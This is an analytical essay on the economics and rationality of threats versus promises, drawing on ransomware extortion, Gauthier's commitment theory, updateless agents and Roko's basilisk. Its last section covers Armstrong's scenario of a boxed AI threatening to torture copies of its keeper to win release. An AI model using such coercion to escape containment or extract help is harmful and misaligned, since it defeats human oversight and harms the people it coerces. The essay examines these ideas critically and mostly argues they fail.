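Alice's button, Baumann's example, also has an *r*₁ of 2. If pressing it cost her $5,000 instead of $500, *r*₁ would fall to 0.2, and the threat would be worth making only if Bob gave in more than five times out of six. If she demanded $9,000 instead of $1,000, *r*₂ would be 9, and Bob might as well risk refusing. If she demanded $10, *r*₂ would be 0.001. Ransomware gangs, which break into computer networks and demand money from the owners, seem to have noticed the advantage of modest demands. Coveware's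 *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) describes a gang called Akira that attacks mid-sized companies in large numbers. It generally asks for less than gangs that target big firms, and a higher than usual share of its victims pay.

The condition on *t* is much harder to defend. Baumann imagines that Alice's button destroys all her own money as well as Bob's, and says that the threat then lacks credibility because it would hurt her as much as him. It would, but *r*₁ has also fallen to 0.1, which explains the lack of credibility without *t*. Schelling denied that a threat must hurt its target more than its maker. Someone with a new car can threaten to ram an old one, and the other driver will get out of the way if he believes the threat. Slantchev also rejects this requirement in his lecture.

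The two views differ in the violin case. Suppose executing A's threat would do 900 worth of damage to each of them, so that *t* is exactly 1. She gains on average if B gives in more than 47 per cent of the time, and he should give in if he thinks execution is more than 44 per cent likely. Both could easily be true, because the violin is worth so much more to her than to him. When the demand is for money, which is worth the same to both, the first two conditions already guarantee that *t* is above 2, so the third adds nothing.

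Measuring harm in utility instead of money creates a further problem. A's and B's utility scales have no common unit, so one could double *t* just by doubling the numbers on B's scale. The ratios *r*₁ and *r*₂ don't have this problem because each compares outcomes for one person.

Counterthreats lower the first ratio, *r*₁. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives Bob a button too, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If he is certain to press it when she presses hers, carrying out her threat costs her $2,500 and him $11,000. The ratio *t* falls from 20 to 4.4, and *r*₁ falls from 2 to 0.4. Because *r*₁ falls, Alice now needs Bob to give in more than 71 per cent of the time, up from 33 per cent. Even if she thinks there is only a 50 per cent chance that he will retaliate, she needs 60 per cent. Baumann gives the Cold War as a real example. A nuclear power could do terrible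 harm at a small direct cost, but it made no sense to demand money from a rival who could do the same in return.

If Bob's button fails to deter Alice, it raises their combined loss from $10,500 to $13,500. It therefore lowers their expected losses only if it stops her in more than about 22 per cent of the cases where she would otherwise have carried out her threat. It probably does, given how far it raises her break-even point. But Alice also has to believe that Bob would press the button, and she may doubt it because pressing it costs him $1,000. Baumann suspects that people find it easier to commit themselves to retaliation than to extortion.

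### Threats that cost little to execute

The analysis so far assumes that a threatener spends resources only if her threat fails, but she may also have to spend some in advance. *Threats and Promises* (Eaton and Engers, 1994) models a country that wants its neighbour to stop polluting. To be able to punish the neighbour, the country must first spend money, for example on an army, and it cannot get that money back even if the threat succeeds. A harsher punishment requires more advance spending, but carrying it out costs nothing extra.

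If A had to spend 200 before she could threaten B at all, her expected gain from the small threat would drop from 250 to 50. The large threat would gain her 150 more than the small one, unless it cost more to prepare. If that extra cost exceeded 150, she would stay with the small threat. Preparation costs can also favor larger threats. *Factors of extortion scenarios* mentions that they make extortion less attractive, but might lead those who still attempt it to raise both their threats and their demands.

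Eaton and Engers also show that offers can fail when the target's costs are secret. A neighbour that would stop polluting for a small payment may keep polluting for a while to look like one that needs a large payment. In the same way, B might turn down 600 in the hope of 900. He loses nothing compared with the default, but a sale that would have benefited both sides doesn't happen. A neighbour may also bluff when the punishment is weak, putting up with it to persuade the other country that it doesn't work. Neither offers nor punishments worked best in every version of their model.

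Some threats are profitable to carry out. If the harm was going to happen anyway, as with the cruel business, a proposal to stop it for money is really an offer. But carrying out a threat can also become profitable because other people are watching. Suppose A carries out her threat against B, and hearing about it makes the next owner 90 per cent likely to comply instead of 50 per cent. Her expected gain from threatening him rises from 250 to 850. That increase of 600 is more than the 500 she spent on harming B, and there may be many more owners after him.

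Ernesto Dal Bó and his co-authors study a corrupt judge with this incentive. She gives defendants who do not bribe her harsher sentences than they deserve, which builds a reputation that makes later defendants pay. The reputation is worth less if there is nobody to impress. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* gives the example of the United States and the Soviet Union, which had little need to prove their threats to outsiders because they had no other rivals of comparable power.

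Threateners may need such demonstrations more than promisers do. In *Insights from 'The Strategy of Conflict'*, Daniel Filan compares someone who has kept four promises with someone who has made four successful threats. The promiser has given people a reason to trust her fifth promise, but the threatener has never had to carry anything out, so nobody has learned whether she would. To show that she would, she must either let a threat fail now and then and carry it out, or visibly invest in making threats easier to carry out, for instance by hiring thugs. So even a threat that succeeds without being carried out may depend on harm, if its credibility depends on earlier threats that were carried out.

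Baumann thinks a reputation for carrying out threats usually does the threatener more harm than good, because people stop cooperating with her and the target will not trade with her again. He adds that this is far from clear and depends on the setting, since in the mafia such a reputation may earn respect.

### Promises that cost little to keep

Suppose A owns a rare recording, and a copy would be worth 600 to B but cost her almost nothing to make. If she offers him one for the violin and he accepts, she gains 1,000, as much as she would from a successful threat, and he gains 200. If he refuses, neither loses anything. She would have no selfish reason to threaten him unless he were more likely to yield to a threat than to accept the offer. She could add a second recording at almost no extra cost, so the rule that bigger promises cost more doesn't hold for goods that are cheap to copy.

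A promise that is easy to keep may still be broken if whoever made it gains by breaking it. Gangs that steal data promise to delete it if the victim pays. Deleting the files takes no effort, but a gang that keeps them can use them again. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports that many advisers used to recommend paying the gang LockBit because they thought it had a strong financial interest in keeping its word. When police took LockBit down in February 2024, they discovered that it had kept data it had been paid to delete.

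Every threat contains a promise to hold back if the target gives in, since the target gives in only to avoid the harm. Shavell and Spier (2002), in *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, examine what happens when the threatener cannot commit to carrying out the threat after a refusal or to holding back after a payment. If carrying it out would leave her worse off, she cannot extract any money. If she would gain from it, her success depends on whether she can make the threat again after the target has paid, because a target who expects a second demand has less reason to meet the first.

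Companies seem to be learning this. In the second quarter of 2026, only 15 per cent of Coveware's clients whose data had been stolen but not locked paid the ransom, the lowest share on record. Coveware attributes this partly to doubts about what happens after payment. By the formula for A's threat, a gang facing that rate still gains if carrying out a threat costs it less than about 18 per cent of a typical ransom, ignoring the cost of the break-in. Publishing a stolen file costs far less than that, so a gang can keep making such threats even though most victims refuse.

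## Whether it is rational to carry out a threat or keep a promise

A gang can publish a stolen file with little effort, but A's threat to harm B is harder to believe, because carrying it out would cost her 500 and still not get her the violin. Her offer is just as doubtful if he has to hand over the violin before she pays. If B knew that she considered only the future consequences of her choices, he would ignore the threat and turn down the offer.

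The philosopher David Gauthier worked for almost twenty years on how it could be rational to follow through in such cases. In 1984 he defended both carrying out threats and keeping promises. By 1994 he thought his argument justified keeping most promises but carrying out far fewer threats.

### The two farmers

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) adapts a story from David Hume. One farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later. Both would do better harvesting together than alone. But the first farmer is about to sell up and retire to Florida, so he has no reputation to protect and no future harvests to consider, and he doesn't care about his neighbour. Once the neighbour has helped him, he would gain nothing from the work of helping in return. The neighbour foresees this and doesn't help, so they each harvest alone.

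The first farmer would gladly return the help if that were the only way to get it. Gauthier assumes that the farmer is a poor liar and his neighbour a good judge of sincerity, so only a sincere assurance will persuade the neighbour. To give one, the farmer has to intend to return the help, and he can't intend that if he already knows he will have a better reason not to. So he needs a reason to help that still holds after his neighbour has helped him.

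Gauthier imagines an objector suggesting two ways round this. The first is that the farmer's reason to return the help might be strong now and weaker after the harvest. But the farmer can foresee that now, so his assurance still wouldn't be sincere. The second is that he could talk himself into falsely believing that returning the help is rational. That might work, but Gauthier thinks an account of rationality is poor if a rational person has to escape his own rationality to get what he wants. He proposes judging a way of making decisions by all its effects, including the deals it makes possible. A farmer who decides in a way that lets him keep his word gets help with his harvest.

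Gauthier applies the same reasoning to Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A rich man who is very good at reading intentions will pay you a million dollars if he believes at midnight that you intend to drink a toxin in the morning. The toxin would make you ill for a day. You keep the money whether or not you drink. Kavka thought it could not be rational to drink, since by morning drinking gains you nothing. Gauthier thinks you should drink, because otherwise you could not have formed the intention that earned you the money.

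### Gauthier's test

Some assurances are not worth honouring. Gauthier's example is someone who promises to meet a friend whatever happens, forgetting that he needs the time to prepare for an important interview. He should break the promise if the friend would hardly mind. Gauthier's test is to compare how your life will go if you honour a commitment with how it would have gone if you had never made it. If the first is at least as good, you should honour the commitment. Otherwise you should do whatever is best from now on.

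A passes this test when she pays for the violin, because she ends up 400 better off than if she had never made an offer. Suppose she had offered 900 and then learned that B would have taken 600. She should still pay, since she would be 100 better off than with no offer. Gauthier points out that nobody would sell to a buyer who felt free to back out of any offer she later thought too generous. But if the violin turned out to be worth only 500 to her, paying 600 would leave her worse off than if she had made no offer, and by this test she could keep her money.

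His example of a threat involves a lane that two farms share. The farmer at the far end has always helped to maintain it but now plans to stop, because his neighbour needs the lane anyway and will look after it alone. The neighbour threatens to let it fall into ruin if he does. If the threat fails and she carries it out, she has no usable lane, whereas if she had never made it, she would have had a lane and more work, which she prefers. So she should not carry out the threat, and since she can foresee this, she cannot sincerely make it. The same is true of A, who would be 500 worse off after harming B than if she had never approached him.

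Most of the difference arises because a promise comes due after it has succeeded and a threat after it has failed, but some promises also fail Gauthier's test. Suppose mutual help is worth 8 to the first farmer in good weather and nothing in bad weather, while harvesting alone is worth 5. Good weather is 80 per cent likely, so mutual help is worth 6.4 to him on average. His neighbour gets 9 by working alone, 10 if the first farmer returns his help and nothing if he doesn't. An assurance that held only in good weather would be worth 8 to the neighbour on average, less than the 9 he gets alone, so he would refuse. He needs one that holds in any weather. But in bad weather the first farmer would be better off if he had never given that assurance, so by Gauthier's test he could not sincerely give it, even though both men would gain on average.

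### The earlier defence of threats

*Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality* (MacIntosh 2013) describes the central case, which is nuclear deterrence. You lead a superpower and want as little harm to anyone as possible. An enemy may attack, and he can see through bluffs, so you can make an attack less likely only by really intending to retaliate. If he attacks anyway, retaliating just kills more people. In a 1984 article on the subject, Gauthier argued that if it is rational to form the intention, it is also rational to act on it. Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, likewise held that if a threat is legitimate, carrying it out needs no separate justification.

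David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, rejected this step. Forming an intention to retaliate and later retaliating are separate acts, and he thought the first could be right and the second wrong. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, illustrates the same point with a robber who threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that threatening him becomes useless. While insane, he burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Taking the drug was rational, but it is hard to believe that burning the manuscripts was.

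Gauthier gave up the 1984 argument for a different reason. When a threat fails, the threatener learns that making it was a mistake, even if it seemed sensible at the time. If she carries it out, she ignores what she has learned. The farmer whose neighbour has come to help has not learned that his assurance was a mistake, because it worked as he hoped.

### Policies and apocalyptic threats

Gauthier adds that a threat can belong to a policy. Without this, no rational agent could make a threat that she would lose by carrying out. A firm might adopt a policy of cutting its prices whenever a competitor does. In a particular case this may lose it money, even counting the effect on its reputation, but the firm may still be better off than if it had never adopted the policy. Similarly, if A threatens ten owners and six give in, she gains 6,000 and spends 2,000 on punishing the other four. She is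 4,000 better off than if she had never threatened anyone, so by Gauthier's test she can rationally carry out each of those four threats.

The exception is what Gauthier calls an *apocalyptic* threat, one that would bring utter disaster on the threatener if she had to carry it out. Although the chance of that may be so small that the threat looks like a good bet, carrying it out would lose her more than she has gained or could still hope to gain from her policy. For example, carrying out a threat that would cost A 50,000 would wipe out the gains from fifty violins. If the threat failed, she would do better not to carry it out, so she cannot sincerely make it.

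"Apocalyptic" here refers to how bad carrying out the threat would be for the threatener. A threat to torture a million digital minds would not be apocalyptic in this sense if running them were cheap, so Gauthier's limit gives no protection against threats that would be terrible for others but do little harm to the threatener.

The appeal to policies also faces an objection. Parfit thinks that talk of commitment makes sense for someone who has gained from being trustworthy, but much less for threats. He asks why anyone should stick to a disposition that is about to kill him just because it once saved his life. His example is a man who ignores threats, but the question applies equally to A, who keeps the violins she already has whether or not she punishes the next owner.

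### MacIntosh's objection

MacIntosh argues that Gauthier cannot treat promises and threats differently. One of his arguments is that Gauthier's theory supports neither keeping promises nor carrying out threats. The farmer intends to return his neighbour's help because that intention is useful to him. Once the neighbour has helped, it would be more useful to intend not to return it. If usefulness was a good reason to form the intention, it seems an equally good reason to drop it. *Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh 1991) had discussed Mark Vorobej's version of this argument about deterrence, in which it is useful to be a retaliator before the attack and to stop being one afterwards.

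Gauthier replied in correspondence that someone whose commitments lapsed in this way would not have the most useful way of deciding, because other people would know her commitments were empty. MacIntosh agrees but thinks Gauthier has not described a way of deciding that avoids the problem. This seems too harsh. Under the 1994 test, the farmer compares returning the help with never having given the assurance, instead of choosing a new intention after the harvest, and returning the help still comes out ahead. He uses this test because people who use it get help with their harvests.

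A drawback of that defence is that people who carry out threats also get things that others don't. MacIntosh makes this point about nuclear threats, where a leader who cannot threaten accepts the certainty of an attack to avoid a small chance of something worse. If we judge ways of deciding by how well we can expect life to go, Gauthier's 1984 theory does better than its replacement. Gauthier answers that someone who carries out an apocalyptic threat can see that she is heading for disaster, and that no theory can make an agent's choices look best from every point in time. MacIntosh admits that intuition doesn't settle which theory is better.

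His other argument is that the 1994 theory contradicts itself. Suppose the leader could have herself brainwashed into wanting revenge on anyone who attacks. The theory implies that she should, because it would probably prevent an attack, and also that she should not, because it would give her an intention that Gauthier counts as irrational. MacIntosh concludes that the only coherent theory makes both promises and threats rational, by letting an agent's desires change. The leader would still want as little harm as possible, except that after an attack she would most want to retaliate. He thinks a fully rational person would need no brainwashing for this, since her desires would change by themselves as soon as the change was useful.

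The best reply, which draws on Lewis, is that it can be rational to have oneself brainwashed even if the resulting intention is irrational, because the act and the intention are separate things. These judgments would contradict each other only if a rule against having an intention also forbade everything that would cause it, and Gauthier need not accept that. Lewis adds that if an implanted desire clashes with everything else a person wants, acting on it is rational only in a minimal sense.

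This reply preserves Gauthier's distinction but offers little protection against threats, because a threatener can still change her desires or build a machine that acts for her. MacIntosh mentions an irremovable exoskeleton that would push its wearer's finger onto the button. People rarely have such means, but an AI that can edit its own goals might easily bind itself to carry out a threat.

### What makes promises and threats believable

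In Gauthier's example, a farmer moves to Florida so that the ordinary reasons for keeping his word don't apply. Brams and Kilgour think Gauthier's earlier reasoning about deterrence makes sense only where prior commitments guarantee that the threatener will carry out the threat. Some kinds of commitment suit promises better than threats.

Repeated dealings can make it rational to carry out a threat as well as to keep a promise. Suppose that after each deal between A and B there is a fixed chance of another like it. If A breaks her promise to pay B, she saves 600 but loses all later deals, each worth 400 to her. Paying is therefore worthwhile if the chance of another deal is at least 60 per cent. If she fails to carry out a threat, she saves 500 but can't threaten B again. Suppose that B would always give in once she had punished him, so that each later threat would be worth 1,000 to her.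 Punishing him is then worthwhile if the chance of another opportunity to threaten him is at least a third.

Promises have an advantage because B wants the deals to continue, but he wants the threats to stop. To escape them, he might move away, hide his next violin or find an ally. He might also refuse again after she has punished him, and then she has spent 500 for nothing.

Reputation works in a similar way. A wants everyone to hear that she pays her debts, but she wants only future targets to hear that she carries out her threats.

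**Third-party enforcement** favours promises most clearly. If B hands over the violin and A doesn't pay, he can sue, and a court will normally make her pay what she owes, so she gains nothing by breaking her word. No court will make her carry out a threat to wreck his house. Extortion is a crime even if the threatener never acts on the threat, and a court can undo a sale that B agreed to under duress. An expected penalty of 250 would cancel A's average gain from a threat that works half the time.

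A could also reassure B by leaving the 600 with a solicitor before he hands over the violin. In principle she could back up a threat by depositing 1,000 that she would lose if she didn't punish him, but whoever held the money would be helping her commit a crime. The mother can leave the holiday tickets with an aunt only because cancelling a holiday is legal.

The law allows some threats, and courts don't enforce every promise. A creditor may threaten to sue, and a guard who gives a prisoner the key to his cell for a promised bribe can't sue if the prisoner doesn't pay. People who broke the law to help an AI in return for a promised reward couldn't sue for it either, and an AI powerful enough to ignore the courts could break its promises to anyone.

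**Binding instructions to a successor** matter when whoever made a promise or threat may be gone before it is time to act on it. For example, an AI might be replaced by a newer version. British prime ministers write sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Nobody else knows what the letters contain, so they deter mainly by leaving an enemy unsure. A commander who opened one would face an especially clear case of Gauthier's problem, because retaliating could no longer protect anyone.

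Instructions can bind a successor as tightly to a threat as to a promise. But if they leave any room for judgment, the successor is more likely to keep a promise than to carry out a threat, because a helper who is owed payment can present the agreement and complain if the successor ignores it. When a threat has failed, usually nobody wants the successor to carry it out, and the person it would hurt will argue against it.

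### Updateless agents

An updateless agent, like the mother who cancels the holiday because that was the best policy, doesn't need any of these devices if others can predict what it will do. Suppose A is such an agent and B can tell for certain whether she would follow through. B will accept her offer only if she would pay, and she gains 400 if he accepts, so she pays. A policy of carrying out threats is worth 250 to her on average if half of all owners give in, so she spends the 500 on harming B when he refuses.

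This is close to what Gauthier believed in 1984, and it has no exception for apocalyptic threats. If A loses 50,000 by carrying out a threat that works 99 per cent of the time, making it sincerely gains A 490 on average. An updateless A would therefore carry it out in the one case in a hundred where it fails. An updateless farmer would also return his neighbour's help in bad weather, so he could make the deal that Gauthier's test rules out.

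The answer is less clear if B can only partly tell what A would do, because some people will then trust a cheat or give in to a bluff. Suppose 90 per cent of owners comply when A always follows through.

| | Average cost of following through | Average gain from the policy | Following through is better if bluffing would work on fewer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise to pay 600 | 540 | 360 | 36% of owners |
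| Threat that costs 500 to execute | 50 | 850 | 85% of owners |

If 80 per cent of owners would comply even with a bluffer, A does best to carry out her threats and break her promises. Keeping her promises would mean paying nine owners in ten, whereas carrying out her threats would mean punishing only one in ten. Sincerity therefore has to increase compliance far less to make threats worth carrying out than to make promises worth keeping. This reverses Gauthier's ranking. An updateless AI whose intentions were hard to read might be more likely to carry out its threats than to keep its promises.

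Promises are still safer than threats for an updateless agent in one respect. If B will refuse whatever A does, A loses nothing by having a policy of keeping promises, but with a policy of carrying out threats she loses 500 every time she makes one. Whether she should have a policy of carrying out threats therefore depends on how her targets make decisions. Gauthier suspected that fully rational people might adopt a policy of resisting threats, and that among such people threats would be irrational even though assurances would not be.

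## Upload offers and threats of simulated punishment compared

A can tell B what she wants and what she will do if he refuses. In the best-known argument about simulated punishment, the AI does not exist yet, so its targets have to work out the threat themselves.

### What Roko argued

In July 2010 a user called Roko posted the argument on LessWrong, a community blog founded by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. It concerned a benevolent AI of the kind Yudkowsky hoped for, which would pursue what humanity would want on reflection. About 150,000 people die every day, as RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* points out, so each day without such an AI means deaths it could have prevented. Roko thought the AI might therefore have committed itself to punishing people who knew about the danger of human extinction but gave less than all their spare income to preventing it. People who had thought about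 the punishment would be in the most danger, because it could influence them, while those who had ignored the whole problem would be safe. The idea became known as Roko's basilisk, after the mythical reptile that kills with a glance, because merely hearing the argument was supposed to put people at risk.

*A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (Bensinger, 2015) explains that Roko meant his argument as a reason not to build an AI of this kind. He wasn't trying to raise money. When another user said that threats of torture would bring the developers a mob with pitchforks instead of donations, Roko replied that he was on the side of the mob.

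Most LessWrong users rejected the argument, according to LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk*. Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and banned the subject for about five years. He later wrote that he had never believed a benevolent AI would torture people, but had worried that somebody might find a version that worked. The ban made the idea famous, because LessWrong users couldn't discuss it there and outsiders assumed that they believed it. In 2014 *Slate* called it "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". A few people found it very upsetting, including some who were fairly sure that it was silly. Bensinger could find no example of anyone using it to ask for donations, although several websites had said that people did.

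### The premises, with punishments and with rewards

The argument needs five premises:

1. Somebody will build a powerful AI that punishes people who knew it might exist and didn't help.
2. The AI will be able to reconstruct those people, including the ones who have died.
3. What happens to a copy matters to the original.
4. People who live before the AI can foresee its policy.
5. Foreseeing the policy makes them help.

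If all five are true, the AI comes into existence sooner because of punishments it carries out later. An example on LessWrong has an agent who has read the program of an AI that nobody has built yet. The program does things the agent likes if the agent has left it a large sum of money, and things the agent dislikes otherwise. The AI never has to state its threat, because the agent already knows the program.

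That program contains an offer as well as a threat, and the offer could be made without the threat. Suppose somebody will build a powerful AI that gives a long and happy life as an upload to everyone who knew it might exist and helped. Suppose also that it can reconstruct its helpers, and that they regard the uploads as themselves, or close enough. If they can foresee all this, they have a reason to start helping now.

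An AI could carry out either the offer or the threat without copying people who are still alive when it arrives. Roko's post described a world of plenty that would be a living hell for the less generous donors, who might well still be alive to experience it.

| Premise | Threat of simulated punishment | Upload offer |
|---|---|---|
| The AI will exist | People have a reason to stop anyone from building it | People have a reason to build it |
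| It can reconstruct people | A rough copy may be enough, and people who refuse may destroy their records | The copy has to be good, but helpers can preserve their brains or sit for scans |
| A copy's fate matters to the original | Selfish people must identify with the copy, but kind people need only pity it | Helpers must identify with the copy, unless they would work to make a stranger happy |
| People can foresee the policy | They are safer not knowing | They gain by finding out |
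| The policy changes what people do | They may help, do nothing or fight the AI | They may help or do nothing |

### What the threat and the offer share

For selfish people, both the offer and the threat depend on whether a copy would be them. A selfish person who works for an AI because he expects to wake up as an upload has just as much reason to dread the torture of an equally accurate copy. Kind people can care about a copy's suffering without identifying with it, which RationalWiki overlooks when it calls the basilisk meaningless to anyone who doesn't identify with their copies.

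An AI that carries out an upload offer or a threat of simulated punishment has to spend computing power after people have already made their decisions. A thousand years of happiness and a thousand years of misery would need roughly the same hardware and electricity if the minds were equally complex, and the same machines could run either. So it would be hard to tell from the hardware an AI builds whether it intends to reward people or torture them.

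Accepting an upload offer could make a later threat easier. A helper who sits for a careful scan gives the AI a much better copy than it could piece together from letters and recordings. If the AI later wants more from him, it could threaten to punish that copy without having to reconstruct him first.

### Where the symmetry ends

People gain from being willing to accept offers and lose from being willing to give in to threats. Suppose again that someone values the rest of an ordinary life at 40, a long life as an upload at 1,000, and helping the AI at −20. If the AI makes offers only to people who will accept them, she ends up with 980 if she would accept and 40 if she wouldn't. If it threatens only people who will give in, she ends up with 20 if she would give in and 40 if she wouldn't.

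Knowing how the AI thinks therefore helps someone who might receive an offer but endangers someone who might receive a threat. In 2010, Yudkowsky told Roko not to think about such AIs in enough detail to give them a motive for blackmail. He added that people should leave any worthwhile bargain with them to a friendly AI. Whether anyone can accept offers while ignoring threats is a separate question, but someone who has never worked out what an AI would threaten has fewer threats to ignore.

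The threat also gives people a reason to act together against the AI, because it can't punish anyone if nobody builds it. Each person has reason to help only if she fears that enough others will. For the threat to work, people would have to settle on building this AI rather than a harmless one or none at all. An AI that rewards its helpers doesn't face this problem, since the helpers are glad when others join in.

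A person can turn down an upload offer by refusing to be scanned, but she can't prevent an AI with enough records from making a suffering copy of her, and she may not know that it has done so. The copy is in an even worse position, because it wakes up remembering that it refused and can't change its answer.

Extreme pain may also motivate people more than extreme pleasure. Many people would refuse a day of the worst torture even if it came with a year of bliss. One possible explanation is that brains evolved to feel pains stronger than any pleasure. An animal that is slow to escape a fire can lose all its future offspring in seconds, but no meal or mating could gain it that much so quickly.

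People disagree about whether the worst pains would also be more intense than the best pleasures in digital minds. If the difference is only a product of evolution, an engineer could design pleasures as intense as the worst pains, and the same computing power would produce as much of either. But suffering might be easier to produce, because a mind can go wrong in more ways than it can go right. Pleasure also tends to fade with repetition, while severe pain often doesn't, although an engineer might be able to change that. Nobody can test any of this yet. Some people with suffering-focused ethical views would say the computing power required doesn't matter, because no amount of pleasure can make up for extreme suffering.

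The difference between offers and threats probably remains for copies of existing people. An upload would have a copy of an evolved brain, and changing that brain enough to let it feel far greater pleasure might turn the upload into someone else. The people deciding whether to help also have evolved brains, so even if an AI could produce a pleasure that outweighed any torture, they couldn't imagine it as vividly as they can imagine burning.

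This doesn't necessarily mean that threats take less computing than rewards. Suppose people care as much about one year of torture as about five years of bliss, and simulating a year of either takes the same amount of computing. A reward then takes five times as much computing as an equally persuasive punishment. If 1,000 people know about the AI and 100 help, rewarding the helpers takes 500 years of simulation, and punishing the others takes 900. If 200 help, rewards take 1,000 years and punishments 800. Rewards take less computing whenever fewer than one person in six helps. Hardly anyone seems to have changed their life because of the basilisk, so an AI that wanted to influence people this way would do better to promise rewards.

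### The AI gains nothing afterwards

Punishing people can't bring the AI into existence any sooner, because by then it already exists. Yudkowsky described this in 2014 as the most blatant obstacle to the basilisk. Even an AI with a planet full of computers would gain nothing by using a tiny fraction of them for torture.

This objection relies on causal decision theory, and Yudkowsky had proposed an alternative. LessWrong explains the disagreement with a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get $10 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets $15 and the other gets nothing. A causal decision theorist defects even against an exact copy of herself, because her choice can't affect the copy's. The copy defects for the same reason, so they get $1 each. Under Yudkowsky's *timeless decision theory*, an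 agent takes into account that her copy will reason exactly as she does, so both cooperate and get $10 each.

Roko assumed a similar link between a person and the AI. If she can predict the AI accurately, she will foresee its later decision to punish, so that decision can influence her. Yudkowsky accepts that such a link could in principle give an AI a reason to follow through. But he points out that the AI would most prefer that people believe in the punishment without its having to use any resources on it, which corresponds to defecting while the other player cooperates. The AI has a reason to follow through only if the person would have noticed that it was not going to.

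An AI that had promised uploads would also be tempted not to follow through, but it would have more reasons to keep its promise. Keeping it would pass Gauthier's test, whereas carrying out the punishments would pass only as part of a policy that had benefited the AI overall. The AI might also still need people, who would notice whether it had rewarded its earlier helpers. If it shared human values, it might want to thank those helpers.

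A strong objection to Roko's original version is that its AI is supposed to have human values. Yudkowsky thought it obvious that a benevolent AI wouldn't torture anyone, because torture conflicts with those values. More recent versions avoid this objection by making the AI indifferent to people, with the sole aim that it or others like it should exist. Its cruelty is then easier to believe, but people also have more reason not to build it.

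### Opposed demands

The basilisk resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the rewards of heaven and the punishments of hell outweigh whatever they give up by believing. Singler (2018), in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, treats thought experiments of this kind as a form of implicit religion. A standard objection to Pascal is that there could be other gods who punish people for believing in the wrong one. Similarly, one AI might punish everyone who failed to help it, and a rival AI might punish everyone who helped the first.

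If a person thinks the first AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance of existing and the rival has a 0.9 in 1,000 chance, helping lowers her risk of punishment by only 1 in 10,000. If the rival is more likely, helping raises her risk. She would also have to consider AIs with stranger demands, such as one that punishes people for having worried about such threats.

Horosphere, a LessWrong user who has defended the basilisk, replies that the possibilities aren't equally likely. An AI has a predictable reason to want to exist, so a demand for help in creating it is more predictable than most other demands. That is true, but wanting to exist doesn't make the AI more likely to exist unless people respond to what it wants. Nor can people work out from this motive which AI they should help. Someone who helps one company build a powerful AI may be delaying another company's AI.

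Horosphere also suggests that AIs built by different civilisations might form a coalition. They could agree to reward, or at least not punish, creators whose AI was typical of all such AIs. This would remove the conflict between their demands, but people on Earth would have to guess what a typical AI is like without having seen any of the others.

The same uncertainty applies to rewards, but it matters less there. Suppose one AI offers a good life to those who help it, and another offers one to those who don't help the first. Whatever a person chooses, at worst she misses out on a reward. If the two AIs make threats instead, one of them may punish her whichever she chooses.

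### Predicting an AI that does not exist

In 2014 Yudkowsky wrote that nobody on Earth, including him, knew enough to set themselves up for this kind of blackmail even if they tried. Two programs that can read each other's code might be able to rely on each other, but a person reading about a hypothetical AI doesn't have its code. She can't tell an AI that would really punish her from one that would only benefit from her believing it would.

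Horosphere has answered that a threatened person might not need to understand the whole AI, because most of its mind has nothing to do with punishing people and the part that does might follow an argument simple enough for a human to understand. But someone can understand every reason for punishing refusers and still not know whether another part of the AI will overrule those reasons. In exchanges on LessWrong in 2025 and 2026, other users added that the AI would know people couldn't check whether it had punished them, so it could skip the punishment.

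Horosphere remained unconvinced. They wanted a proof that the basilisk couldn't work, or at least a very powerful argument, and doubted that anyone had either. None of these objections is a proof, since each depends on assumptions about how a very unfamiliar agent would reason. LessWrong users who think the basilisk fails don't all agree on why.

But nobody needs a proof to ignore the threat. Even a terrible punishment is a reason to help only if helping makes the punishment less likely. A person who can't tell which AI will exist, what it will want or whether it will follow through has no good reason to think her help would reduce the risk. Helping an AI like this could easily make things worse, since it can torture people only if somebody builds it. Of the three objections, the one about human ignorance seems the strongest, because it still applies if the AI uses timeless decision theory.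 The same ignorance means people shouldn't count on rewards from an unknown future AI, although someone who helped one and got nothing would have lost only the effort.

### A boxed AI that copies its keeper

An AI that already exists can avoid some of these problems by saying what it wants. Stuart Armstrong described such a case in February 2010, five months before Roko's post, and RationalWiki lists it among the basilisk's forerunners. An AI confined to a computer, able to communicate only through a text terminal, tells its keeper, Dave, that unless he lets it out, it will create several million conscious copies of him and torture each for a thousand subjective years. Each copy will first relive Dave's last five minutes exactly, and will be tortured only if it also refuses to let the AI out. The AI then asks Dave how sure he is that he isn't one of the copies.

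Roko's argument works on a selfish person only if he identifies with his copies, whereas Dave needn't care about copies, because he may be one. If there are three million copies and he can't tell whether he is one of them, he might put the chance that he is the real Dave at about one in three million.

In the threat, however, the AI creates the copies only after the real Dave has refused, so every copy is of someone who said no. An exact copy would presumably say no as well, so Dave is in effect choosing one answer for all of them. If he says yes, there will be no copies, but he will have released an AI that uses torture to get its way. If he says no, the AI may torture millions of copies, provided it can make them and sees some point in doing so.

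Both conditions are doubtful. The AI knows Dave only from what he has typed, and that is far too little to copy his mind. It also has to finish before he switches it off. Three million copies suffering for a thousand years each would experience three billion years in total. Even if Dave took an hour to switch it off, the AI would need enough computing power to run about 26 trillion human minds at normal speed. It could threaten to escape and torture the copies later, but Dave could prevent that by destroying it first. And if it did know him well enough to copy him, it would also know whether he was likely to switch it off when threatened.

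Dave could use the same trick against the AI. He could resolve that if people ever build an AI they can trust, he will ask it to run billions of copies of him in this situation and give a happy life to each one that refuses. If he expects to keep that resolution, he is more likely to be one of those copies than a copy run by the boxed AI.

### Simulated rewards for AIs

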